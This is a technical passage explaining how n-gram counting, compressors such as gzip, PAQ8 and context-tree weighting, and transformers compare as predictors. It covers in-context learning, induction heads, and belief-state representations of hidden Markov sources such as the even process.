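Some of the improvement may come from passages that the test set shares with the corpus. The filter removed a document only if at least 80 per cent of its 13-token sequences appeared in the test text, so a quoted paragraph or a standard legal notice could remain. To check, Liu and colleagues used Wikipedia articles written between April and August 2023, after the corpus was complete. Llama-2 13B improved by 0 to 6 per cent on these, against 23 per cent on the Pile. With a more elaborate method that chose λ separately for each token, the improvement was 3 to 20 per cent. New Wikipedia articles differ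 from the Pile in other ways, but the Wikipedia figures are probably a better guide to the improvement on unfamiliar text.

### Why accurate steps don't make usable text

Liu and colleagues warn that the mixture isn't ready to generate text. In preliminary experiments, it sometimes predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the text then digressed.

The accuracy test cannot reveal this problem, because a person wrote the preceding text at every step. When a model generates text, more and more of the preceding text is its own output. Infini-gram can only produce tokens that have followed the current match somewhere in the corpus, so each new token makes the match one token longer, and the number of passages containing it never grows. Sooner or later one passage is left, and the model copies it to the end of the document. In a mixture, the network can break the match by producing another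 token, but the counts then come from a short match of perhaps two or three words, which may be from a text on any subject.

Such errors barely raise perplexity. Suppose a source of nonsense replaces a good predictor for one token in ten, at random. The right token keeps at least 90 per cent of its former probability, so the loss rises by at most log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits per token. Yet only about 12 per cent of twenty-token passages would be free of nonsense. Mixing in the n-gram model lowered Llama-2 70B's loss by 0.24 bits per token, which would more than offset that rise. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites older research showing that models with good likelihood scores can generate poor samples, and vice versa.

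Looking further ahead helps somewhat, even with a very weak predictor. In *Can gzip be a language model?*, Nathan Barry (2026) used gzip to continue a prompt in the style of Shakespeare. Like Delétang and colleagues, he scored each possible continuation by its compressed length. He put only about 30,000 bytes of Shakespeare and the most recent text before each continuation, because gzip can look back only 32 kilobytes.

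Choosing one byte at a time failed because compressed length is a whole number of bytes, so many candidates tie. The program therefore runs a beam search. It keeps the 32 most compressible partial continuations, extends each by every byte that occurs in the corpus, and repeats this until they are 24 bytes long. It then adds one of them to the text. The outer program does all the looking ahead, and gzip only supplies lengths. The program also leaves all but the last 80 bytes of its own output out of gzip's input, because otherwise the most compressible continuation is often a repeat of what it has just written, as happened with PAQ8 and Knoll's name.

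The output has speakers' names in capitals, line breaks in plausible places, and lines such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". In the notes to his code, *gzipt*, Barry calls the sample somewhat cherry-picked. A wider or longer search would find strings that compress better, but it would not select for speeches that make sense, because the compressed length contains no information about who is speaking to whom.

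### How far n-gram rules reproduce a transformer

If counting can predict nearly half of all tokens, perhaps transformers make many of their predictions in a similar way. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how often a simple count-based rule gives the same prediction as a transformer.

Nguyen's rules can keep each of the last seven tokens, drop it, or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training data. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third accepts any word in the middle position, so it also counts what followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". For each token, Nguyen chose from 378 such rules the one whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same most likely token.

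They agreed on 79 per cent of tokens for a transformer with 160 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and on 68 per cent for a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia. One story, for example, reads "Roxy loved to climb". The transformer predicted "play" instead of "climb", and so did a rule that applies when "loved to" appears shortly after the start of a sentence.

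Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, so these figures are much higher than any fixed rule could reach. A single rule that always uses the longest match of up to seven tokens agreed with the transformer on only 56.7 per cent of tokens in TinyStories and 43.9 per cent in Wikipedia. In principle, the choice of rule could supply all the information needed to identify the token, because specifying one of 378 rules can take up to 8.6 bits, while encoding the token with the TinyStories transformer takes only about 1.6 bits.

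Some evidence counts against such a trivial explanation. As the rules became longer and more varied, their whole probability distributions moved closer to the transformer's, not just their top predictions. But even with the best rule, about 27 per cent of the probability was still on different tokens. Nguyen calls the rules a description and not an explanation, because his method does not predict which rule the transformer will resemble.

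He also trained the same transformer five times, with the data in a different order each time. Where the five versions gave similar predictions, an n-gram rule usually came close to them, even for contexts that were rare in the training data. N-gram rules thus seem to describe the predictions that stay stable across training runs better than those that change with the order of the data.

Agreement with the best of Nguyen's rules on TinyStories stayed at about 78 per cent as models grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that agreement with a fixed 5-gram model declines with size. In the Pythia series of research models, the rank correlation fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. Perhaps larger models still resemble some n-gram rule at most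 steps, but switch between rules in ways that no single rule captures.

### From frequent words to longer contexts

The resemblance to n-gram models is strongest early in training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 snapshots of language models during training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They compared the log-probability each model assigned to tens of thousands of words, in sentences absent from the training data, with three simple quantities: how common the word is, its probability under a 5-gram model, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

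All the models went through the same three phases. At first their predictions increasingly followed word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. Separate comparisons with n-gram models from n = 1 to n = 5 fit this pattern, with the correlation peaking later for each larger n.

In the first phase of training, when a model has learned little except which words are common, the three quantities together explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The share then fell, most sharply in the largest models, but stayed above half. The largest models were already overtaking smaller ones on standard benchmarks at this stage, so their advantage probably came from something the three quantities don't capture.

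Even the remaining half may overstate the role of n-grams in ordinary use, because each test item was a single sentence. The models had no earlier paragraphs to draw on, and a 5-gram model's short window is less of a disadvantage in a single sentence than in a long document.

### Where counting wins and where it loses

Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that assigns the same probability to every string. The transformer needs either n−1 attention heads, each picking out one of the preceding tokens, or n−1 layers. The proof applies to transformers whose attention can give a token zero weight, whereas the attention in most real models gives every token at least a little weight.

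In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether training actually finds such a solution. They generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 strings from each, and trained several kinds of predictor on those strings. They then measured how far each predictor's probabilities for whole strings diverged from the true ones, where zero is a perfect match.

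In the first group, the probabilities after each context were drawn independently, so knowing what follows one context gave no information about any other. Counting did much better than the transformer here. With n = 6 and an alphabet of eight symbols, counting scored 3.0 and the transformer 67.1. There are 32,768 possible contexts, and the training strings contain about two million symbols, or roughly sixty examples per context. With sixteen symbols, there are about a million contexts and only two examples of each. Counting did much worse with this larger alphabet, at 50.4, but still better than the transformer, at 86.4.

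In the second group, each symbol had its own list of numbers, and one formula turned the numbers for the context into probabilities, so similar contexts had similar continuations. Counting was still slightly ahead of the transformer for n = 4 and n = 6, but with n = 8 and 64 symbols the transformer did better, scoring 9.5 against 25.7 for counting. That case has more than four trillion possible contexts, so most of those in the test strings never occurred in training. Unlike counting, the transformer could use what it had learned from similar contexts.

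A small neural network that saw only the last n−1 symbols beat both of them throughout the second group. The advantage over counting therefore comes from learning features that many contexts share, and networks other than transformers can learn them too.

Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, found a similar difference in text. They built n-gram models that combine neighbouring tokens, then combine the results, and so on up a tree, learning the features at every level. On TinyStories, these models did far better than infini-gram and other count-based models, and kept up with large transformers for contexts of up to about seven tokens. Deep transformers did better with longer contexts, although Das and colleagues think that better training methods for their models might narrow the gap. Up to seven tokens, the learned and count-based n-gram models had the same window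 and differed in whether their features were learned.

### Is a language model a very large n-gram table?

Every transformer with a fixed context length is an n-gram table if the term covers anything that assigns probabilities from a limited number of preceding tokens. That is true but uninformative, because it leaves open where the probabilities come from. The more interesting claim is that they come, at least approximately, from counts of what followed the same words in training.

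A network can't contain such a table in full. Llama-2 70B, like Chinchilla, takes up 140 gigabytes, and it was trained on two trillion tokens. An infini-gram index of that many tokens would take up 14 terabytes, a hundred times the size of the model, and the text alone would take up four terabytes. The network could store only a small selection of the counts or a compact summary of them.

The claim explains many individual predictions quite well. It covers the endings of words and names, set phrases, and much of what a model learns first. Engineers also use n-gram counts for these easy predictions. *DART* (2026), for example, speeds up a large language model with a 3-gram table that scores candidate tokens in a few microseconds. The claim also explains some mistakes. Michaelov and colleagues found that trained models still give common words too much probability compared with a 5-gram model.

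*OLMoTrace* (2025) uses infini-gram to find long matches between a model's output and its training data. These matches can show where a phrase may have come from, but they do not by themselves show that the model copied it, because text written by people also contains long matches. When Liu and colleagues had Llama-2 70B continue documents using a common form of random sampling, the distribution of match lengths was similar to that in human writing. Always choosing the most likely token produced longer matches, which suggests more copying.

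N-gram counts don't explain how a model chooses among many possible rules, or how it handles contexts that match nothing in the corpus word for word. Nguyen gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, where the instruction is far outside a seven-token window by the last line. Fixed counts from training also can't account for patterns that appear only in the prompt, which transformers continue with the help of attention circuits called induction heads. Ordinary text is a poor test of how much memorised sequences can explain, because so many of its phrases have been written before. In a board game, a few random moves produce a sequence that no table contains, and illegal moves are easy to detect.

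## Learning from the prompt: context-tree weighting and transformers

Infini-gram's counts stay the same while it reads a prompt. Adaptive compressors such as PPM and PAQ8 keep updating theirs, so they predict better the further they get into a file. Language models also predict better later in a text, and researchers call this in-context learning. They also use the term for the seemingly more impressive ability to carry out a new task after a few examples or an instruction in the prompt.

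In-context adaptation means only that predictions improve as more of the same sequence arrives, and every adaptive compressor has this ability by design. In-context task learning means doing something new because the prompt demonstrates or describes it. A transformer has neither ability by design, because its weights don't change while it reads a prompt. If it adapts, training must have produced a procedure for adapting.

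### Copying what came next

Many compressors, including PAQ8, contain a match model, which finds an earlier occurrence of the last few symbols and predicts the symbol that followed it. Suppose a match needs at least two letters and the program has read "abracadab". The last two letters, "ab", also start the word, where they are followed by "r", so the match model predicts "r". It then moves one letter along and predicts "a". Both predictions are correct and complete the word "abracadabra". The model next predicts "c", because "c" followed the first "abra". The program tracks how often matches of each length have been right and uses this to set the probability of each prediction.

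Induction heads do something similar inside a transformer. An attention head brings information from earlier positions to the current one, giving some positions more weight than others. If token B followed token A earlier in the prompt, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. First, a head in an earlier layer labels every position with the token just before it. The induction head then attends to the positions whose label matches the current token and copies the tokens there.

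An induction head and a match model can make different predictions. In "abracada", the letters b, c and d follow the three earlier a's. An induction head that attends equally to all three gives each letter a probability of one third, as a table of letter pairs would. A match model that needed only one matching letter would follow the latest earlier "a" and predict "d", although the next letter in "abracadabra" is "b".

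Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested copying with random token sequences that are unlikely to appear in any training text. The prompt consisted of ten random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens, and then the first ten again. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters gave the target as their top prediction in more than 98 per cent of cases. The rate was 52 per cent for the model with 160 million parameters and 5 per cent for the one with 70 million.

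The larger models can't have memorised these answers. But a match model copies random symbols just as well, so near-perfect copying is evidence only of in-context adaptation. Niu and colleagues found that the transformers copied rare tokens less accurately at every model size, although Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had described induction heads in 2022 as continuing such patterns "regardless of what A and B are". In the largest model, the correlation between accuracy and a token's place in the vocabulary, a rough guide to its rarity, was −0.76. Rarity makes no difference to a match model, which only checks whether bytes are equal.

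### Weighting every context length

A match model relies on a single earlier passage. Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, uses counts for all context lengths up to a maximum D and learns from the data how much weight to give each one. It is designed for variable-order Markov sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the next bit depends only on the last bit if that bit is 1, but on the last two bits if it is 0. The source has three contexts, 1, 10 and 00, which are the leaves of a small tree, each with its own probability that the next bit will be 1.

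The compressor is given neither the tree nor the probabilities. Trying every tree separately is impractical, because contexts of up to five bits already allow 458,330 trees.

Context-tree weighting keeps counts for every context, long or short. If a zeros and b ones have followed a context s so far, the estimated probability that the next bit after s will be 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying the estimates for all the symbols that actually followed s gives p_e(s), the probability of those symbols if s is already long enough. The alternative is that the symbol before s matters as well. The algorithm combines the two possibilities:

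p_w(s) = λ p_e(s) + (1 − λ) ∏ p_w(qs).

Here qs is the context s with one more symbol q in front of it, and the product runs over all possible symbols q. For contexts of the maximum length D, p_w equals p_e. λ is the probability, before seeing any data, that a context needs no further symbols. The version for bits uses λ = ½.

Given the bits 01010101, preceded by a 1, and contexts of at most one bit, context-tree weighting averages two possibilities. The first is that context is irrelevant, which gives the four zeros and four ones a probability of 0.00107. The second is that the previous bit matters. The four zeros all follow a 1 and the four ones all follow a 0, so each group has a probability of 0.273, and the product is 0.0748. The average is 0.0379, so the eight bits take 4.7 bits to encode, compared with 9.9 without contexts. The second possibility contributes 98.6 per cent of the total.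 It predicts a 0 next with probability 0.9, while the first gives ½, so the program predicts a 0 with probability 0.89 without any built-in rule that the bits alternate.

No predictor can have a lower expected log loss than this algorithm on sources drawn by the following random process. Starting from the empty context, the process stops with probability λ or else adds a branch for each possible symbol, then repeats this at each branch until it reaches depth D. It draws the next-symbol probabilities for each final context from a fixed distribution, which also determines the ½ in the counting formula. The value of p_w for the empty context is then the probability of the sequence, averaged over all trees and all settings of their probabilities. The sum over trees reduces to the short recursion because, for any one tree, the probability of a sequence is a product with one factor for each final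 context. To find the probability of a candidate next symbol, the program computes p_w for the sequence with that symbol added and divides it by p_w for the sequence without it. Each new bit requires updating only D + 1 contexts.

A guarantee also holds for each particular source. For the tree with contexts 1, 10 and 00, with D = 3 and a file of 3,000 bits, the bound given by Veness and colleagues is about 25 bits more than a coder that knew the source would need. Five of those bits are for identifying the tree, and most of the rest are for learning its three probabilities.

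Real files don't come from such sources. Veness and colleagues changed the recursion in context-tree weighting so that the preferred context length could vary over time. This consistently improved compression on the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files.

### Transformers trained on the same problem

The best possible predictor is known here, so researchers can measure exactly how well a trained network adapts. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of 1,536 symbols from an alphabet of three. Each sequence came from a newly drawn source with contexts of up to five symbols. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on new sources.

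Single-layer transformers had only slightly lower loss than a predictor that ignores context and counts how often each symbol has occurred. Transformers with two or more layers closely matched the loss of context-tree weighting along the whole sequence, and adding layers beyond four did not appear to help. Kneser–Ney smoothing, an established n-gram method that works mostly from one fixed context length, did poorly. There are 243 contexts of five symbols, so each has occurred about six times by the end of a sequence, and dividing the examples this way wastes many of them whenever a shorter context would have been enough.

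Some of the attention patterns resemble steps of the algorithm. In the first layers, Zhou and colleagues found heads that attend to positions a fixed short distance back, which would copy the latest symbols to the current position. In later layers, they found heads that attend to earlier positions where the same last few symbols had occurred, which makes them induction heads with a longer context. They checked one of these heads at two positions in a sequence, and it attended exactly to the places where the last three symbols matched.

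They also proved that a transformer with D + 2 layers can implement context-tree weighting exactly. In their construction, the first layer copies the last D symbols to each position. For each context length up to D, the second layer finds earlier positions with the same last symbols and collects the frequencies of the symbols that came next. The other D layers carry out the recursion, starting from the longest contexts. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions for context lengths 0 to D.

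The construction also suggests why attention-only networks did badly in the experiment. Attention computes averages, so it can find that "a" followed a context three quarters of the time, but it can't directly distinguish three cases out of four from 300 out of 400. The weights depend on these counts. In the construction, feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, recover the counts from several averages.

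Training therefore found a procedure that does nearly as well as the one people designed for the compressor, though it may not be the same procedure. The exact construction needs seven layers for contexts of five symbols, but trained networks came close with two, so at least those networks must be using an approximation. To see how, Zhou and colleagues built the first two layers by hand and trained only the feed-forward and output layers that followed. This hybrid performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer, and worse when they withheld the counts. They leave open whether training would ever find the exact construction.

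This result was also easier to obtain than it would be with text, because all the training sequences came from the random process for which context-tree weighting is optimal. The training loss therefore rewarded exactly this behaviour, across millions of slightly different examples.

### Why next-token training rewards learning

Prequential coding explains why ordinary next-token training can produce a learning procedure at all. To encode a dataset this way, one trains a model on the first item, uses it to encode the second, retrains on both, encodes the third, and so on. If T is the learning method and T(d_1 … d_i) is the model it produces from the first i items, the total length is

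−Σ log₂ p_(T(d_1 … d_i))(d_(i+1)) bits.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam’s Razor*, point out that this is the same sum as a transformer's next-token loss over a sequence. The weights play the part of the learning method, and the activations after reading the first i items play the part of the model it has learned so far. Minimising the loss over many different sequences therefore means looking for weights that learn quickly from a prompt. (Whether the network does this by a kind of gradient descent during its forward pass is a separate dispute.)

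Fast learning favours simple explanations, because a simple rule takes few examples to find. In the alternating bits above, the learner that could use the previous bit saved more than five bits out of ten. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that next-token training therefore penalises complicated explanations as well as inaccurate ones. As with any compressor, the full length must also include the learning method, which for a large transformer means billions of weights. Elmoznino and colleagues also found that the learning methods transformers acquire can underfit and fail on tasks unlike those in training.

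In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a transformer on sequences from many different 4-gram models, so it had to infer each model from the prompt. During training, the loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. These plateaus lay at the losses of predictors that count single symbols in the prompt, then pairs, then triples. This resembles the progress from word frequency to longer n-grams that Michaelov and colleagues saw in language models, except that here the counts come from the prompt.

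For a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the gradient is nearly zero at these intermediate solutions when sequences are long and weights are large. Once the network predicts as well as it can from the last symbol alone, small changes that still use only that symbol bring no improvement on average, so training does little to move the network toward using longer contexts.

Prediction training doesn't always lead to a general learning procedure. In one task from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on draws from a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mix of ball types. One good strategy is to memorise the urns and work out which one the current draws come from. Another is smoothed counting, which works for any urn. With eight types of ball, if four of the first ten draws are red, smoothed counting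 gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 28 per cent, on the next draw.

The transformers behaved as if they had memorised the urns when there were few of them, and counted when there were many. At intermediate numbers, they counted first and switched to memorising as training continued, which lowered the training loss but made their predictions worse on new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute these changes to a trade-off between loss and complexity, since memorising predicts the training urns better but requires a more complex representation as their number grows. Zhou and colleagues trained their transformers on a new source in every sequence, so there was no fixed list to memorise. Text lies between these cases, because it contains endless new documents but also repeats the same facts and phrases.

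The length of the training texts also matters. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models of up to 750 million parameters on the same number of tokens from books, with different context windows. Accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked at a window of around 2,048 tokens and declined for longer ones. They argue that training does less to store information in a model's weights when the model can find it in the context. An empty compressor is the extreme case, since everything it learns about a file comes from the file.

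### Photographs, speech and weak baselines

The best-known demonstration that a language model adapts to unfamiliar data is from 2023, when Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, which had trained mainly on text, to compress small greyscale patches of photographs and short pieces of recorded speech, 2,048 bytes at a time. Chinchilla 70B compressed the images to 43.4 per cent of their raw size and the speech to 16.4 per cent according to the paper's abstract, or to 48.0 and 21.0 per cent according to its results table. Either way, it beat the image format PNG, at 58.5 per cent, and the audio format FLAC, at 30.3 per cent. None of these figures includes the size of the model.

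Some of Chinchilla's ability to compress images and sound must come from adapting to the prompt. The small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the same images larger, so training on text doesn't by itself help with pixels. Most of the systems' compression rates also improved quickly over the course of a sequence. Chinchilla may have seen images or sound encoded as text during training, since some of its data came from websites and code repositories, but Delétang and colleagues consider this unlikely.

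It is much less certain how far this adaptation exceeds what a compressor can do. Brightness usually changes little from one pixel to the next, and a program that counts such changes could learn this within a few rows. The baselines weren't strong either. The general-purpose compressor LZMA2, working on the whole file, reduced the images to 57.9 per cent of their original size and the speech to 29.9 per cent, slightly better than the specialised formats. Chinchilla 1B reduced the images only to 62.2 per cent, behind both LZMA2 and PNG. The comparison didn't include PAQ8, PPM or context-tree weighting, the compressors that adapt best. It therefore shows that a large language model adapts to pixels and sound, but not that it adapts better than a good compressor based on counting.

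A weak baseline can also make a compressor look too clever. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, used gzip to sort texts by topic. If two texts share many phrases, compressing them together saves space. With C(x) for the compressed length of x, they measured the distance between texts x and y as

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

A new text then gets the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection. In one of their examples, a news item about a tiny flying robot from Japan compresses better with another item about such a robot than with one about the swimmer Michael Phelps. They reported that gzip beat BERT, a pretrained transformer from 2018, on all five datasets that differed from BERT's training text, four of which were in languages with little digital text.

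Opitz (2023) reran the method in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* and corrected two problems. The original evaluation mostly used two neighbours, so every disagreement between them was a tie, and it counted a tie as correct if either neighbour had the right label, which someone classifying a new text wouldn't know. The test and training data also appeared identical in one dataset, which consisted of short Filipino texts about dengue fever.

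With ties broken at random, gzip's average accuracy on the other seven datasets fell from 82.0 to 73.0 per cent, against 88.1 per cent for BERT. BERT now led on the news datasets in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, three of the languages in which gzip had seemed to win.

Opitz added a simpler method that measures only the share of longer words that two texts have in common. It reached 74.4 per cent, a little more than gzip, and took about five minutes on a test where gzip took almost sixteen hours. A linear classifier trained on word counts reached 87.8 per cent, almost as good as BERT. Jiang and colleagues had included such a classifier, and it beat gzip on four of seven English datasets even though gzip was scored generously. The results of gzip and BERT on these tasks are weak evidence about understanding, because counting words is nearly enough to do well.

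### Applying a new rule

None of the count-based predictors described so far has learned a new task from a prompt. PAQ8 repeated a name it had just seen, but when a new name was due, it matched the preceding letters to earlier text and continued with the Bay of Bengal. These predictors struggle because a count records what followed a particular context, while applying a rule to a new item often requires producing a combination they have never seen.

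Niu and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind, which was to copy the word in a given position. The prompt contained examples such as "40 ids node -> ids" and "Tim crane yes -> crane", followed by three new words and an arrow, and the right answer was the new word in the same position as the words copied in the examples. When each list had four words, the largest Pythia model copied the last word correctly 90 per cent of the time and the first 78 per cent. It got the second and third words right only 22 and 30 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among the four. The words were random, so memorised answers can't explain the successes, and a general routine for copying from any position would not fail on the middle words. They conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but falls short of a symbolic algorithm.

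*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which copying a similar example and applying the rule lead to different answers, unlike in most tests of this kind. The prompt defines endings for made-up words: "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It then gives three combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to give the form for "big many wug". Applying the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings from the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

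A match model would give the copied answer. The last letters of "wug-or-" appear earlier only in "zud-or-um", so the model would continue with "um". The word "many", which should decide the ending, is too far back to affect the match.

Of the 17 language models that Yang and colleagues tested, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. The preference didn't depend simply on size, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. The researchers also blocked the models' attention to single parts of the prompt. In the models that copied, blocking the ending of the closest example had a larger effect than blocking the word "many". In the models that applied the rule, blocking "many" had the larger effect, by several times.

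Checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2-7B, show how this develops during pretraining. The requested word began to influence the answer more than the closest example did somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not write the correct form without being given options until about 3.6 trillion. For a long time, it used the right part of the prompt but still gave the wrong answer. Eleven of the sixteen checkpoint series never reached the required accuracy, so a lot of next-token training doesn't guarantee this ability.

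A programmer could make a compressor pass this test by adding a context that combines the last adjective on the line with the position of the ending, because "many" has already appeared twice with a final "nak". But as with the bracket model in PAQ8, the programmer would have to know the structure of the task beforehand. The transformers that pass use the definitions even though the words and endings are new in every prompt. An instruction such as "answer in capitals" is even harder for a compressor that relies on counts, because its wording looks nothing like the text that should follow.

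What the transformers learn can still be quite narrow. Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B, which had copied, and replaced 3 per cent of the text with documents that define endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the two candidates' combined probability fell from 82 per cent to almost nothing. But when they trained five larger models on such documents, they found no reliable improvement on other tests of combining known parts.

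They also trained SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises in which a passage defines a term or label and a question depends on the definition. Its accuracy at sorting questions into types with made-up names rose by 17.6 percentage points, but its answers on the made-up words stayed the same. These models seem to learn each way of using a prompt separately, from text where it helps prediction, so success on one such task is weak evidence that a model can learn another.

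## Hidden states that no fixed window can track

Zhou and colleagues compared transformers with context-tree weighting on sources that never depended on more than the last five symbols, so a long enough window was always sufficient. Some very simple sources can't be predicted as well as possible from a window of any fixed length. For these, a predictor has to keep a state, which is a summary of all the symbols so far that it updates with each new one.

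### The even process

The standard example is the "even process", which has two hidden states, A and B. In state A, the source either emits a 0 and stays in A or emits a 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in pairs, so every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, which gives the process its name.

A 0 shows that the source is in state A. An observer can then track the state exactly by noting whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (state A) or odd (state B). In A, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so encoding it takes one bit. In B, the next symbol is certain and takes zero bits. The source spends two thirds of its time in A, so the lowest possible average loss, the entropy rate, is 2/3 bit per symbol. An observer can reach it with one bit of memory.

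Suppose a predictor has access to only the last ten symbols. If they include a 0, it can work out the state by counting the 1s after the last 0, so the state is ambiguous only when all ten are 1s. That requires five coin flips in a row to come out as 1, which has a probability of (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, whichever state the source started in. Because this probability is the same for both starting states, A still has a probability of 2/3 and B of 1/3 after ten 1s. The predictor's best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, which gives an expected loss of 0.918 bits. An observer who knew the state would lose 0.667 bits on average at the same positions. The limited window therefore adds about 0.25 bits to the loss at one position in 32, which is 0.008 bits per symbol overall, or 1.2 per cent of the entropy rate.

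Adding two symbols to the window halves this excess, but it never reaches zero. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* reports almost the same rate of decline from a numerical fit. *Inferring Markov Chains* reports that a predictor needs a window of about ten symbols to get close to 2/3 bit. It also compared windows of one to four symbols and found that the data supported the even lengths more strongly than the odd ones, so the fixed-window models still gave a hint of the hidden structure.

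A predictor that doesn't track the state can thus score almost as well as one that does. The difference of 1.2 per cent is about the size of nncp's lead over cmix on Wikipedia. The entropy rate also doesn't show how much memory a source requires. In the golden mean process, each symbol is a coin flip, except that a 0 is always followed by a 1. It has the same entropy rate and share of 0s as the even process, but a predictor needs only the last symbol.

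The missing state matters only in long runs. After a 0 and twenty 1s, the next symbol is a coin flip, and after twenty-one it must be a 1. The ten-symbol predictor assigns a probability of 2/3 to a 1 in both cases. Only about one 0 in a thousand is followed by a run that long, so someone looking for the state should test the predictor on long runs instead of relying on its average loss.

A programmer could easily fix the compressor by adding a context that records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd. The compressor would then need to learn only two probabilities, and its predictions would be right for runs of any length. It would also pass all three tests of a world model, because a probe could read the parity, changing the parity would change the predictions, and the context would work on unfamiliar sequences. But the programmer would have built that world model, like the model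 of nested brackets in PAQ8.

*Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) presents a method that infers more from the data. It takes a large set of candidate machines with one to five hidden states and calculates how probable each one is, given a sequence. With data from the even process, the method soon gave the correct structure a high probability. However, people had supplied the list of candidates. A transformer trained on next-token prediction has no such list, so any state it tracks must come from training.

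### Belief states

In the even process, a single 0 reveals the hidden state. For many other sources, an observer is never certain of the state and can only track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

To update a belief state, the observer needs a matrix T^(x) for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. If η is the row of current probabilities, the new row after x is

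η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For the even process, with A listed first and a semicolon between rows, the matrices are T^(0) = [½ 0; 0 0] and T^(1) = [0 ½; 1 0]. An observer who has seen nothing starts from (2/3, 1/3). A 1 turns this into (1/3, 1/3), which normalizes to (1/2, 1/2). A second 1 gives (1/2, 1/4), which normalizes to (2/3, 1/3) again. The belief state alternates between these two values until a 0 arrives and makes it (1, 0). After that, it is always (1, 0) or (0, 1).

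A belief state may have to contain more than the next prediction requires. For example, a source might repeatedly emit two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Before either random bit, the correct probability of a 1 is one half. An observer who keeps only that probability will not know when the predictable bit is due. Training on next-token loss therefore rewards a network for keeping distinctions that don't affect the next prediction, because they will affect the loss a few tokens later.

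### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in the residual stream of small transformers trained on sources of this kind. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Their first source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, and the symbols never reveal with certainty which state it is in. Each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state, and together the points form a fractal.

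A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the last layer to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal. It still did so when fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the regression place every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not forced the activations into the expected shape.

In Mess3, however, the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so the network might have represented only the probabilities. The source with two random bits and a predictable third can distinguish these possibilities, because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R²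 of only 0.31. No single layer contained all the belief states, but the layers together did.

Shai and colleagues read the belief states from the network but did not test whether it used them. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the same source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, although training produced one here.

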